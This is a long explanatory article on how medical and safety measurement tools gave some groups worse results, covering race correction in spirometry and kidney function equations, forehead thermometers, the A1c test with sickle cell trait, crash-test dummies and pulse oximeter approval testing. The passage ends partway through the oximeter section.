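After the American Civil War, the astronomer Benjamin Gould compiled lung measurements of Black and white Union soldiers. He did not mention that the formerly enslaved soldiers had eaten worse food, lived in more crowded camps and suffered more tuberculosis and typhoid. Bhakta and colleagues note that his work looked neutral because he did not tie lung capacity to human worth, and that researchers kept citing it into the twenty-first century. In 1896, Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the Prudential insurance company, used the difference in lung capacity to argue that Black people were physically inferior. The scholar Kelly Miller replied that living conditions in crowded cities were damaging Black people's lungs.

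The fixed correction factor dates from 1974, when Charles Rossiter and Hans Weill published a study of asbestos workers in Louisiana and proposed lowering the expected values for Black people by 13.2%. They argued that Black and white workers lived and worked in similar conditions. *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) quotes their reasoning that social and economic factors "may be unimportant" because study after study had found the difference. But Black people in those studies could also have been consistently poorer, so the repeated finding could not rule those factors out. The same workers also showed no racial difference in how much breathing capacity they needed for a given level of exercise, which gave no reason to apply a correction when judging whether someone was fit to work.

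Supporters could still present the correction as a way to protect Black workers. In its 1978 standard for cotton dust, the US workplace safety agency proposed a 15% adjustment to keep employers from unfairly rejecting Black applicants because of lung tests, though it acknowledged other data suggesting a difference of 8%. The American Medical Association (AMA) added a fixed adjustment to its guide for rating impairment in 1984, and the American Thoracic Society recommended one in 1986. Hughes (2024), in *Ethnicity corrections in pulmonary function test reports*, recalls that for many years laboratories could choose to lower predicted lung function by 10 to 15% for patients of African or Asian ancestry.

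Manufacturers then built race correction into the software. Lundy Braun, who has written a history of the spirometer, told Brown University (2013) that operators "do not necessarily know that lung function is automatically adjusted". A doctor reading 91% on a report might have no reason to ask which reference value the percentage was based on.

From 1999, separate equations for each group increasingly replaced the single scaling factor. The first important set came from a US national health survey and covered white, African American and Mexican American people. In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international network of researchers, published equations based on data from 74,187 people in 33 countries. These equations were better in most respects, because the researchers had excluded smokers and used standard methods. But they still rested on the assumption that a healthy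 Black person has smaller lungs than a healthy white person of the same age, sex and height. Of the participants, 57,395 were white and only 3,545 were African American. Bhakta and colleagues add that the African American equation probably does not suit Black people elsewhere in the world.

*A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements* (2023) describes the GLI Global equations, which reuse the 2012 data. Their developers removed race as an input and gave more weight to people from groups with few participants. If the weights exactly offset each group's share of the data, one African American participant counts as much as about 16 white participants. Race therefore still affects how the equations were built, although nobody has to choose a race to use them. The predicted values are close to the 2012 average of the four groups, but the normal range is wider.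 The man with the FVC of 3.90 litres would still be below 80% of predicted, but he might not be below the lower limit of normal.

The American Thoracic Society held a workshop on race correction in 2021 that ended without a consensus. After five more studies appeared, 30 of the 33 participants supported switching to a race-neutral equation, GLI Global, and the society published that recommendation in April 2023. One of the three dissenters believed that ancestral climates had produced inherited differences in body proportions. Another feared a loss of precision. The third agreed with dropping race-specific equations but objected that race had been used to construct GLI Global.

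### What the studies left out

*Twisting Lung Function Measurements Based on Race*, an extract from Braun's 2014 book, is about how the spirometer made racial differences look natural. Braun became interested in the subject through a dispute over asbestos compensation. She and two colleagues searched the medical literature for studies that compared the lung function of white people with that of other groups, to find out whether the researchers had defined race and how they had explained any difference.

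A review found 226 articles, published between 1922 and 2008, that compared lung function in white people and other racial or ethnic groups. About 84% reported lower lung function in the other groups, but 94% did not examine socioeconomic status, and only 17% defined race or ethnicity. Two-thirds had no white comparison group of their own and used measurements from an earlier study, often from another time and place, so differences in equipment, air quality or nutrition could be mistaken for differences between races.

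Many of these researchers had considered social causes. In the articles that found lower lung function, environmental or social explanations appeared 73 times and inherent differences 69 times. Yet only 14 of all 226 articles examined socioeconomic status alongside race. Most researchers who suggested that poverty or pollution might matter had collected no data to test the idea.

The reviewers searched only one database and only for articles in English, so they may have missed some studies. Their conclusion would change only if they had missed a great many careful ones.

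### The circular norm

Suppose two groups would both have an average FVC of 5.0 litres, with a standard deviation of 0.6 litres, if they lived under the same conditions. Members of one group grow up breathing dust, which lowers each member's FVC by 0.7 litres. Researchers measure healthy-looking people in both groups and calculate the lower limit of normal in three ways.

| Norm | Lower limit for the exposed group | Exposed people below it | Unexposed people below it |
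|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed people's norm for everyone | 4.01 litres | 32% | 5% |
| Each group's own norm | 3.31 litres | 5% | 5% |
| Equal mixture of both groups for everyone | 3.51 litres | 9% | under 1% |

With separate norms, the results no longer show the dust's effect. The average exposed person scores 100% of predicted, and both groups have the same rate of abnormal tests. A hospital could test a million more people without discovering anything wrong. Excluding smokers and people with diagnosed lung disease from the reference population would not help, because the dust has reduced lung function throughout the exposed group and most of those affected have no diagnosis.

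The mixed norm behaves like GLI Global. It reveals only some of the damage, because exposed people make up half of the reference population. It also makes the test less sensitive for the unexposed group, whose members now have to lose more lung function before they fall below the limit.

But suppose instead that the missing 0.7 litres has a harmless cause, such as a shorter trunk relative to standing height. Every measurement and every percentage in the table would be the same, but the separate norms would be right, and the unexposed group's norm would wrongly label 27% of the other group abnormal. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need evidence from outside the test, either about what causes the difference or about what later happens to the patients.

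The evidence on what causes racial differences in lung function is mixed. For the man with an FEV1 of 3.50 litres, the equations for Black and white patients differ by 0.66 litres. Reviews of research in white populations suggest that social disadvantage lowers FEV1 by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 litres, so it could plausibly explain a substantial part of such a gap. Premature birth, childhood infections, second-hand smoke and polluted air all reduce lung growth, and in the United States several of these are more common among poor people or people of colour. A 1996 study of South African bank workers found that a detailed measure of social status explained as much of the variation in lung function as race did.

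Other studies attribute less to social conditions. In analyses of US survey data, poverty and education accounted for only about 10% of the difference in lung function between Black and white people. A systematic review found estimates for FEV1 ranging from 2% to 43%. Income and schooling are crude measures of what someone breathed as a child, so the unexplained remainder is not proof of either an innate difference or hidden damage.

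Body proportions have been the leading biological explanation, but the developers of GLI Global found that adding sitting height to the equations did not explain the differences between groups. One earlier study had found that it explained up to 40% of the remaining variation. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because poor nutrition in childhood can affect body proportions. Genetic ancestry is also associated with lung function, but people who share ancestry often share neighbourhoods and living conditions too.

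### What changes without race

In a 2024 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a team led by researchers at Harvard Medical School compared the 2012 race-specific equations with GLI Global. They used data on 369,077 people from two US national surveys, a US study of heart disease, the UK Biobank and the US lung transplant registry. They first tested which equations better predicted breathlessness, hospital admission, new lung disease and death.

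Their measure was the C statistic, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome had a lower lung function score than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. For death from any cause within ten years, both sets of equations scored 0.620. For new COPD, the race-specific equations scored 0.786 and GLI Global 0.792. Across all outcomes, the differences ranged from −0.008 to +0.011.

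The switch could change whether 12.5 million of the 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who can do the test properly count as having impaired breathing. It could also change impairment ratings for 8.16 million people, eligibility for jobs such as firefighting for 2.28 million, and COPD severity grades for 2.05 million.

| Outcome after switching to GLI Global | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
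| Impairment without obstruction | +2.34 million | −5.37 million |
| Moderate to severe COPD | +428,000 | −1.10 million |
| Disqualified from firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million |
| Moderate to severe rating for compensation | +638,000 | −938,000 |
| Veterans' disability payments per year | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion |

Findings of impairment without obstruction would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people, and fewer Americans overall would have that finding. Payments to Black veterans would rise by about 17%, while those to white veterans would fall by about 1%. Some of the totals exaggerate the practical effect. The firefighting figure, for example, covers adults who have worked around dust or fumes, most of whom will never apply to a fire department.

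Two equations can be equally accurate by the C statistic and still give millions of people different results, because the C statistic mostly reflects how people rank within their own group. Switching equations moves all Black patients down by similar amounts and all white patients up, so the ranking within each group barely changes. Only comparisons between people of different races can change much. In the UK Biobank, where 95% of participants were white, about nine pairs in ten would be two white people, so a C statistic from such data could hardly have revealed a problem with the equation for Black patients.

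When the researchers used a fixed threshold, the lower limit of normal, to predict outcomes, GLI Global generally identified more true cases among Black participants but also gave more false alarms. Among white and Hispanic participants, it generally identified fewer true cases and gave fewer false alarms. Changing the equation is much like moving the alarm threshold on an oximeter, which also trades missed cases against false alarms.

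Data from individual hospitals show a similar redistribution. Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues (2023), in *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, reanalysed tests from 8,431 patients. Under the race-neutral equations, the share of Black patients with restriction rose from 26.8% to 37.5%, and the share of white patients fell from 22.6% to 18.0%.

### Are the newly abnormal patients ill?

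If race correction had been hiding disease, patients whose results change from normal to abnormal without it should get worse faster than those whose results stay normal. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (Vyas, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 24,662 patients who had repeated spirometry at Massachusetts General Hospital between 1997 and 2020. Switching to the race-neutral equations, GLI Global, moved 19.2% of the 988 Black patients from normal to abnormal on FEV1 or FVC, and 15.0% of the white patients from abnormal to normal.

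| Black patients' FEV1 result | Average FEV1 decline per year |
|---|---|
| Normal under both equations | 1.59% |
| Normal under race-specific, abnormal under GLI Global | 2.06% |
| Abnormal under both equations | 1.89% |

Vyas and colleagues conclude that the new classifications appear accurate. The pattern fits that conclusion, but the evidence is weak. Only 110 Black patients had a reclassified FEV1, and the difference between their decline and that of patients who stayed normal was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance. FVC did not follow the pattern. Reclassified Black patients lost 1.08% a year, while those who stayed normal lost 1.16%. The researchers suggest that deaths among the sickest patients may have distorted the FVC results, but they had no mortality data to check this.

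Studies that compare lung function with other signs of disease give the race-neutral approach somewhat better support. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* (2023) reports that including race in the equations did not help explain breathlessness or lung abnormalities on CT scans. Black and white people with the same percent predicted also have more similar survival when a single equation is used for both. Bhakta and colleagues warn that the survival result could be a coincidence, because lung disease is not a major reason why Black Americans die younger. Any equation that lowered Black patients' scores by the right amount would match the survival gap, whatever caused the gap.

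### The arguments over removal

Supporters of removing race correction point out that race is a poor guide to an individual's biology. Genetic variation within racial groups exceeds the variation between them, and definitions of race differ from country to country. They also argue that an equation that lowers the expected lung function of one group should be used only if there is evidence of its value, and race-specific equations have not been shown to predict patients' health better than race-neutral ones. Bhakta and colleagues place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to keep using race.

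Most opponents of a quick change worry about what happens to people near a threshold, and do not claim that Black people's lungs are innately smaller. Bhakta and colleagues give several examples of patients whose treatment or costs would change with the equation.

| Patient and threshold | Black equation | Average equation | Consequence of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with scarred lungs; transplant referral if FVC is below 40% | 42% | 38% | Doctor refers him for a transplant |
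| Man with lung cancer; exercise test if expected FEV1 after surgery is below 30% | 31% | 28% | He needs another test before surgery |
| Woman buying life insurance; higher premium if FEV1 is below 60% | 60% | 56% | She pays more |

A lower score helps the first patient but hinders the other two. The Harvard-led researchers cite a study in which surgeons who read race-neutral results were less likely to recommend removing a lung cancer in Black patients. That could deny some patients a cure, or spare others an operation more dangerous than anyone had realised. Nobody has the data to tell which happens more often.

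Race-neutral equations could also exclude more Black applicants from firefighting, commercial diving, military service and work around coal or cotton dust, which is the harm the cotton dust adjustment was meant to prevent. It is unknown whether people with lower readings are at greater risk in these jobs. Employers could hire them anyway, test their lungs before the first day of work, and compare later results with each worker's own baseline instead of a population's.

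Over-diagnosis is also a concern, because an abnormal result can lead to scans, anxiety and treatment for a healthy person. Meanwhile, some white patients may lose a diagnosis, a place in a rehabilitation programme or a disability payment. Khazanchi and colleagues accept that these losses deserve attention and suggest phasing in the change. They also argue that the ratings behind the old payments were never more accurate than the new ones.

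How much over-diagnosis occurs depends heavily on which norm replaces the old one. Spirometry now has a mixed reference population, but the main equations for total lung capacity come from white people only. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* (2026) describes a laboratory that replaced its older capacity equations with the GLI ones. The change moved 34.2% of Black patients' tests from normal to abnormal, compared with 5.4% of white patients' tests. Some of those Black patients may have unrecognised disease, and others may be healthy but misclassified by a norm based on white people.

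Much of the argument would matter less if fewer decisions depended on a single cut-off. Cooper and Stanojevic (2026), in *Author Reply*, accept that shared genes and environments may explain some differences between populations, and call for re-evaluating decisions based on thresholds. One alternative to a cut-off is to follow each patient over time. Another is FEV1Q, which divides a patient's FEV1 by a very low value typical of people of the same sex with severely reduced lung function. It uses neither race nor a predicted value, and in several studies it predicted death better than the usual scores. However, researchers have tested it mainly in COPD and in populations with little diversity.

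### Where the correction remains

Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that includes Massachusetts General, and the University of California, San Francisco, have both moved to the race-neutral equation. Opinion among specialists has shifted too. *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, a 2026 survey of 66 US lung doctors, found that 64% preferred race-neutral equations and 9% preferred race-specific ones. The sample is small, and doctors with strong views may have been more willing to answer.

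Rules outside the hospital change more slowly. Khazanchi and colleagues reported in July 2025 that the US workplace safety agency, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the national institute for occupational health still required race-based equations in certain programmes. The AMA's editorial panel had voted in July 2024 to recommend GLI Global, but the change had not yet reached the published guide. Several states legally require assessors to use older editions, so race correction can remain in force there even after the AMA removes it from the next edition.

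## Do other measuring tools show the same pattern?

Four other tools have given one group worse results for years, though not all for the same reason. Kidney specialists built race into their formula on purpose, as lung specialists had. Researchers studied a forehead thermometer more than a hundred times before anyone properly compared its accuracy across races. Doctors knew that some blood conditions can distort the standard diabetes test, but a large study of how sickle cell trait affects it appeared only in 2017. Crash researchers have known for at least 25 years that women die more often than men in similar crashes, but US regulators still have no test dummy modelled on the average woman.

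### The race factor in kidney function

The glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. To measure it, staff inject a marker such as iohexol and track how quickly the body clears it. That takes hours, so doctors usually use an estimate, the eGFR, which a laboratory calculates from creatinine, age and sex. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. Muscular people with healthy kidneys also have more of it, which makes their eGFR too low.

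The first widely used equation for estimating kidney function appeared in 1999 and raised the result by 21% for Black patients. The justification was that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons" (quoted in Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026, *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*). Its 2009 successor raised the result by 15.9%. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, the developers fitted the 2009 equation to data from 9,254 people in ten studies and kept a race factor because Black participants had higher measured GFR at the same creatinine level.

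The factor mattered most near a threshold. In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis starts accruing waiting time for a donor kidney when the eGFR falls to 20. If a Black patient's eGFR is 18 before the race factor is applied, the factor raises it to 20.9, and waiting time does not start until the unadjusted figure falls to 17.3. For someone losing 2 points a year, that is 16 months later than for a white patient with identical blood results. The factor also affected diagnosis. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimates that removing it would class about 981,000 more Black adults as having kidney disease, raising the rate from 5.8% to 10.4%.

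It is harder to say whether the race factor was an error. Unlike lung specialists, kidney specialists could check their predictions against a reference standard, measured GFR. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, describes two teams that made this comparison and disagreed. Inker and colleagues refitted the equation without race and found that it assigned patients to stages of disease about as well as before, though a modest bias remained. Hsu and colleagues found that leaving race out made creatinine equations more biased and less accurate, even after adjusting for other influences on creatinine.

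Hsu's result weakens the muscle explanation but suggests the average difference was real, whatever its cause. If so, a race-neutral equation will tend to give results that are somewhat too low for Black patients and somewhat too high for everyone else. Both teams saw a possible solution in cystatin C, a blood protein that also rises when the kidneys fail. Recorded race made no difference to the accuracy of equations based on it.

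In 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force amid what Obayemi and colleagues describe as mounting pressure to remove race-based calculators from medicine. Some participants thought dropping race would be an unscientific concession to activists, while others thought a yes-or-no box for being Black had never been scientific. In 2021, the task force recommended that every US laboratory adopt the refitted equation. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* explains that the main reason was Inker's study.

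### Giving back the waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the US transplant list, banned race-based kidney estimates from July 2022. The ban helped future patients, but people already on the list still had start dates that the old formula had delayed. The network's board therefore approved a second rule in December 2022, which took effect in January 2023 (OPTN, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*). Transplant centres had a year to search their records for old blood tests on which the race-based eGFR was above 20 and the race-neutral eGFR was 20 or below. They then applied to have the patient's start date moved earlier.

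Khazanchi and colleagues studied the national results. HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had received credit by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years. The new rule coincided with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. Donor kidneys are scarce, so more transplants for Black candidates could mean fewer for others. If the supply had been fixed, the other candidates, who made up 69% of the total, would have lost about 2.4 transplants per 1,000 listings. Their estimated change was a rise of 0.6, which was not statistically significant. The study compared trends before and after one date, so anything else that changed for Black candidates at that time could explain part of their gain.

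Many eligible patients gained no waiting time from the correction. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black candidates whom the national list had flagged. Only 109 gained time, with an average of 2.7 years and a gain of 21 years for one patient. The centre could find no qualifying blood test for another 104. Nine had died, 26 had left the list, and 26 had already received a kidney. Two other centres reported success rates of 26% and 54%. The correction depended on old results scattered across clinics, emergency departments and commercial laboratories. Patients who discover their kidney disease only when they need emergency dialysis may have no earlier test.

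### Fevers that a forehead thermometer misses

A temporal artery thermometer scans the forehead for infrared radiation and estimates the temperature of the blood beneath. Hospitals were using it by 2010, when a small study compared it with bladder probes. Emory University (2022) notes that the thermometer model its researchers examined had featured in more than 100 clinical studies but had not been robustly evaluated by race before hospitals widely adopted it.

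The Emory team selected 4,375 patients with a suspected infection from four hospitals' records between 2014 and 2021. Each patient had a forehead and an oral reading within an hour of each other, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Forehead thermometers may be less accurate than oral thermometers in Black patients* (2022).

| Patients | Average, forehead | Average, oral | Fever by forehead | Fever by oral |
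|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,031 Black patients | 36.98 °C | 37.05 °C | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| 2,344 white patients | 36.97 °C | 36.95 °C | 10.8% | 10.2% |

The gap was wider among patients who had both readings in their first hour. The forehead thermometer showed a fever in 23.4% of Black patients and the oral one in 35.8%. Hospitals use fever to trigger sepsis alerts, so a missed fever can delay antibiotics.

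The average error in Black patients was 0.07 °C. If temperatures follow a normal distribution, lowering every reading by that amount would cut the fever rate from 13.2% to about 11.5%, which would explain just over half of the drop. The rest suggests the error is larger when body temperature is high, as oximeter errors grow when oxygen is low. The 2010 study, *Temporal Artery versus Bladder Thermometry during Adult Medical-Surgical Intensive Care Monitoring*, found a weakness of this kind in 14 intensive care patients. Across 736 paired readings, the bladder probe registered 166 fevers and the forehead thermometer registered 49.

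The Emory researchers offer two possible causes. Staff may have scanned Black patients' foreheads less thoroughly, or the skin's emissivity may differ. Emissivity, ε, is the share of the theoretical maximum of heat radiation that a surface gives off. The sensor also picks up radiation from the room that the skin reflects, so the total it receives is proportional to

$$\varepsilon T_{skin}^4 + (1-\varepsilon)T_{room}^4$$

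with both temperatures in kelvin. For skin at 34 °C in a room at 22 °C, lowering ε by 0.01 lowers the apparent skin temperature by about 0.1 °C. A very small difference in emissivity would therefore be enough to produce the average gap, but the Emory team had no measurements of it.

In *Are all thermometers equal?*, Ravi, Vithyananthan and Saidu (2022) tested 200 outpatients in Kano, northern Nigeria, and found that the temporal thermometer read systematically higher than the oral one. If dark skin by itself made temporal thermometers read low, it should have read lower. However, the patients were not in hospital with suspected infections, and the study had no light-skinned group for comparison. The Emory finding is best treated as a real discrepancy, of unknown cause, in one hospital system.

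Some research could not have exposed the problem even with a diverse group of patients. *Going beyond the means*, a review of bias in medical technology, describes a 2021 Australian study that compared non-contact thermometers with temporal artery thermometers, which Australian hospitals treated as the gold standard. Both types estimate body temperature from infrared radiation emitted by the skin. If skin type lowered both readings equally, the two devices would still agree, and both would miss the same fevers.

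### A blood sugar test and sickle cell trait

Haemoglobin A1c (A1c) is the percentage of haemoglobin that has glucose attached. Red blood cells collect glucose throughout their lives, so A1c reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. Doctors have used it to monitor diabetes since around 1980, and the American Diabetes Association accepted it for diagnosis in 2010. A result of 5.7% to 6.4% indicates prediabetes, and 6.5% or more indicates diabetes.

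People with sickle cell trait have one copy of a gene variant that causes sickle cell disease in people with two copies. Most people with the trait are healthy. About 8 to 10% of African Americans have it, according to Brown University's *Sickle cell trait may confound blood sugar readings among African-Americans* (2017). Red cells in people with the trait appear to live for a shorter time and so collect less glucose at the same blood sugar. A doctor can therefore underestimate a patient's blood sugar even when the laboratory counts the sugar-coated haemoglobin correctly.

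*Association of Sickle Cell Trait With Hemoglobin A1c in African Americans* (Lacy, Wellenius and colleagues, 2017) compared 367 people who had sickle cell trait with 4,253 who did not. Average A1c was 5.7% with the trait and 6.0% without it, although direct tests of blood glucose gave similar averages for both groups (Consultant360, *Hemoglobin A1c underestimates glucose concentrations in sickle cell trait*). Someone with the trait whose A1c would otherwise be 6.7% would therefore get 6.4% and miss a diagnosis of diabetes. Using the standard cut-offs, the researchers found about 40% fewer cases of prediabetes among people with the trait (Boggs, 2017, *Sickle cell trait skews common diabetes test*).

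Other evidence conflicts with this. *HbA1c Performance in African Descent Populations in the United States*, a review, includes a study in which the trait did not affect the relationship between A1c and blood glucose. Differences in laboratory method may explain some of the disagreement. *Major Discordance in Hemoglobin A1c Measurement in Sickle Cell Trait*, a 2026 case report, describes a patient with the trait whose A1c differed markedly between two methods. One patient is not enough evidence to be sure, but researchers who used different methods could have reached different conclusions about the same people. Factors other than the trait may also cause errors. Briker, Aduwo and colleagues (2019), in *A1C Underperforms as a Diagnostic Test in Africans*, found that the test performed poorly in African immigrants to the United States even when they had no haemoglobin variant, anaemia or nutritional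 deficiency.

Comparing results by race would have hidden the effect of the trait. If the test reads 0.3 points too low for 9% of African Americans, the group's average falls by less than 0.03 points. The review cites a study of people without diabetes in which A1c averaged 0.19 points higher in African Americans than in white people. An analyst who looked only at race would probably have worried about too many diagnoses among African Americans, and correcting for that would have made the test less accurate for those with the trait.

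The researchers advised doctors to order another glucose test when an African American patient's A1c is within 0.3 points of a threshold, but did not propose a new cut-off. Doctors can follow this advice without knowing who has the trait. That is useful because many people who have it are unaware of it, especially those born before hospitals screened newborns, as Medical Xpress' *Sickle cell trait may confound blood sugar readings among African-Americans* (2017) notes.

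### Crash-test dummies

A crash-test dummy stands in for real people, much as a reference population does. Its sensors record forces and movements, which engineers convert into a risk of injury. A car that protects the dummy protects real people only if their bodies respond as the dummy does. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has included dummies in its regulations since the 1970s. NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026) explains that early designers concentrated on a midsize man, then scaled that design down to represent a woman smaller than 95% of women. *Dynamic Responses of Female Volunteers in Rear Impact Sled Tests* reports that the average man corresponds to a woman in the 90th to 95th percentile for height and weight.

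To find out whether women fare worse, researchers cannot simply count deaths, because men and women have different kinds of crashes. Leonard Evans, a traffic safety researcher, developed a method that uses a second person in the same car as a measure of how bad the crash was. With a male passenger in the front seat each time, the relative risk for a female driver is

$$R = \frac{A/B}{C/D}$$

where A is the number of female drivers killed, B the number of their passengers killed, and C and D are the same counts for male drivers. Abrams and Bass (2024), in *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes*, give an example with belted drivers of about 25 and male passengers aged 25 to 34. Among cars with female drivers, 59 drivers and 53 passengers died. Among those with male drivers, the numbers were 103 and 110. R is then 1.19, or a 19% higher risk for the women. Counts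 this small are unreliable, so Abrams and Bass averaged over many such comparisons.

Across all US car crashes from 1975 to 2020, 25-year-old women were 20% more likely to die than men of the same age. In crashes from 2010 to 2020, they were 12% more likely to die. Evans published a similar result in 2001, so regulators had evidence of the gap by then at the latest.

NHTSA estimates a smaller gap, of 18.3% for cars from model years 1960 to 2009 and 6.3% for those from 2010 to 2020. For the newest cars in its data, from model years 2015 to 2020, it has reported a gap of 2.9%. These results are compatible with those of Abrams and Bass, who grouped crashes by when they happened, so their recent figure includes many old cars. That figure also applies to young adults, among whom the gap is widest.

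The difference between women and men is more persistent for injuries. NHTSA ran 150 statistical models for different injuries and types of crash, and women had a significantly higher risk in 26% of them, compared with the 2 or 3% expected by chance alone. In frontal crashes, women's risk of a moderate or worse injury was 46% higher, and for the foot and ankle it was 128% higher. For most serious injuries, however, the difference was not statistically significant.

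The dummies' share of the gap is less certain. The difference in deaths shrank as manufacturers introduced better airbags and seat belts, before anyone had tested a car with a dummy designed from female bodies. But scaling down a male dummy does seem inadequate. Height was not significantly associated with risk for 86% of the injuries NHTSA studied, so women's smaller stature cannot explain much of the difference. NHTSA's *THOR 5th Percentile Female* rates the old small-female dummy as a poor imitation of a real woman in the neck, shoulder, chest, abdomen and legs, and a good one only in the head.

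The most direct evidence concerns whiplash. Swedish insurance data show that some seats protect men's necks much better than women's. Carlsson, Kullgren and Svensson (2026) simulated rear impacts with average-sized male and female dummies in one such seat, from the Saab 9-3, in *Rear impact responses of 50th percentile female and male dummies*. A related paper, *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests* (2026), added a seat from the Audi A4. The male and female dummies responded noticeably differently, and the researchers concluded that a test with one could not predict the result for the other. Two seats are a small sample, but both had already performed differently for men and women in real crashes.

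Pressure from Congress helped bring about a change. In instructions attached to a 2022 spending bill, a House committee complained that NHTSA had worked on new dummies for almost 15 years, and told it to report on differences between the sexes. Engineering problems caused some of the delay. The chest of the new female dummy, THOR-05F, broke during rear-seat tests, and NHTSA had to redesign it. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Design* announced the finished specifications in November 2025. NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* reported that official tests would probably not use the dummy before 2027 or 2028. The dummy still represents a very small woman rather than an average one.

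### The six cases side by side

The count in the table starts from the first published evidence of a difference between groups. For the two race corrections, that evidence was the reason for the correction, so it existed from the start.

| Tool | Type of failure | Introduction to first evidence | Evidence to change | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse oximeter | Published, but manufacturers did little and many users never heard | Up to 10 years (1980s to 1990) | 31 years, to an FDA warning (2021) | Pandemic and a large study of hospital records |
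| Spirometry | Deliberate adjustment | None (correction factor from 1974) | 49 years, to a race-neutral recommendation (2023) | Campaigns against race-based formulas; new studies |
| Kidney equation | Deliberate adjustment | None (1999) | 22 years, to a race-neutral equation (2021) | The same campaigns; a task force |
| Temporal thermometer | Not measured by race | At least 12 years (2010 or earlier to 2022) | No general change after 4 years | None so far |
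| A1c with sickle cell trait | Known in principle, disputed in size | 7 years from use in diagnosis (2010 to 2017), longer from first use | No new cut-off after 9 years | None so far; researchers advise extra tests |
| Crash-test dummies | Known and tolerated | Up to about 30 years (1970s to 2001 at the latest) | 24 years, to a new design (2025) | Pressure from Congress |

Acting on a failure often took longer than finding it. For oximeters and both race corrections, the delay continued for decades after the evidence was public. The thermometer is the only clear case in which nobody had looked, and a single analysis of existing hospital records revealed the discrepancy.

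The triggers are connected. The spirometry and kidney decisions both followed a wave of criticism around 2020 of how medicine uses race. CERCA, a New York City coalition that campaigns against race-based clinical formulas, counts the American Thoracic Society's change on spirometry among its successes. The oximeter findings also drew attention to other devices, and the Emory researchers compared their thermometer result with those findings. Three or four of these cases might have remained unresolved much longer without the events of 2020.

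Six cases also cannot show how long such failures usually last, because the list omits failures that are still hidden and devices that somebody corrected early. Suppose that three equally common kinds of failure all began in 1990 and take 10, 30 and 50 years to be discovered. Their true average is 30 years, but an observer in 2026 sees only the first two and calculates an average of 20. If engineers quietly fixed the 10-year failures, the observer sees only the 30-year ones. Omitting hidden failures lowers the average and omitting corrected ones raises it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

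The table omits devices that did not fail in this way and failures that no one has discovered. Hewlett-Packard's ear oximeter, for example, is not in the table because its engineers calibrated it on people of many skin colours before selling it. Undiscovered failures are most likely in groups that records do not identify. Hospitals and police record race and sex, which define the affected group in five of the six cases. The sixth case affected people with sickle cell trait, and it came to light only because researchers had tested people's genes.

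## Why did approval tests and standards not show the problem?

Before applying to sell a new oximeter, manufacturers usually compare its readings with arterial blood samples from volunteers. This method can reveal an error on dark skin, as the San Francisco laboratory showed in 2005 with a similar experiment. The approval tests did not show the error mainly because a typical test included about a dozen healthy people, perhaps two with dark skin, and because the pass mark applied to everyone's readings combined.

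### The desaturation study

The standard test is called a desaturation study. A healthy adult wears the oximeter and has a catheter in an artery so that staff can draw blood repeatedly. Staff reduce the oxygen in the volunteer's air supply until a second oximeter shows that saturation has settled at a chosen level. They then take a blood sample and record the reading from the oximeter being tested at the same moment, which avoids the ten-minute delays that complicate hospital records. They repeat this at other levels, usually covering the range from 100% down to 70%.

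In March 2013 the FDA recommended that manufacturers test at least 10 people of varying age and sex and collect at least 200 pairs of readings. It recommended that at least two volunteers, or 15% of the group if that was more, be "darkly pigmented". The FDA based this share on census figures for race rather than the range of skin tones in the population. It also recommended that ARMS, the pooled measure of error, be below 3 points for finger clips and below 3.5 for ear clips and for sensors that measure reflected light. If errors follow a normal distribution, an ARMS of 3 means that about a third of readings are off by more than 3 points. All of this was guidance, so manufacturers could propose another approach.

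The international standard, which most manufacturers cite in their US applications, was less demanding. Its first version appeared in 1992. The 2017 edition described a similar test on healthy adults but did not specify how many volunteers to test or their demographics, so a manufacturer could meet the standard without testing anyone with dark skin. Its ARMS limit was 4 points, according to *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*.

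The FDA's *Review of Pulse Oximeters and Factors that can Impact their Accuracy* (2022) examined a sample of 44 manufacturer applications from 2000 to 2020, half from before the 2013 guidance and half from after it.

| | 22 applications before the guidance | 22 applications after |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of volunteers | 12 | 12 |
| Accepted only healthy volunteers | 22 | 22 |
| Gave skin colour categories | 11 | 21 |
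| Included each volunteer's data | 12 | 21 |
| Label mentioned dark skin as a source of error | 2 | 6 |
| Label mentioned nail polish or artificial nails | 15 | 17 |

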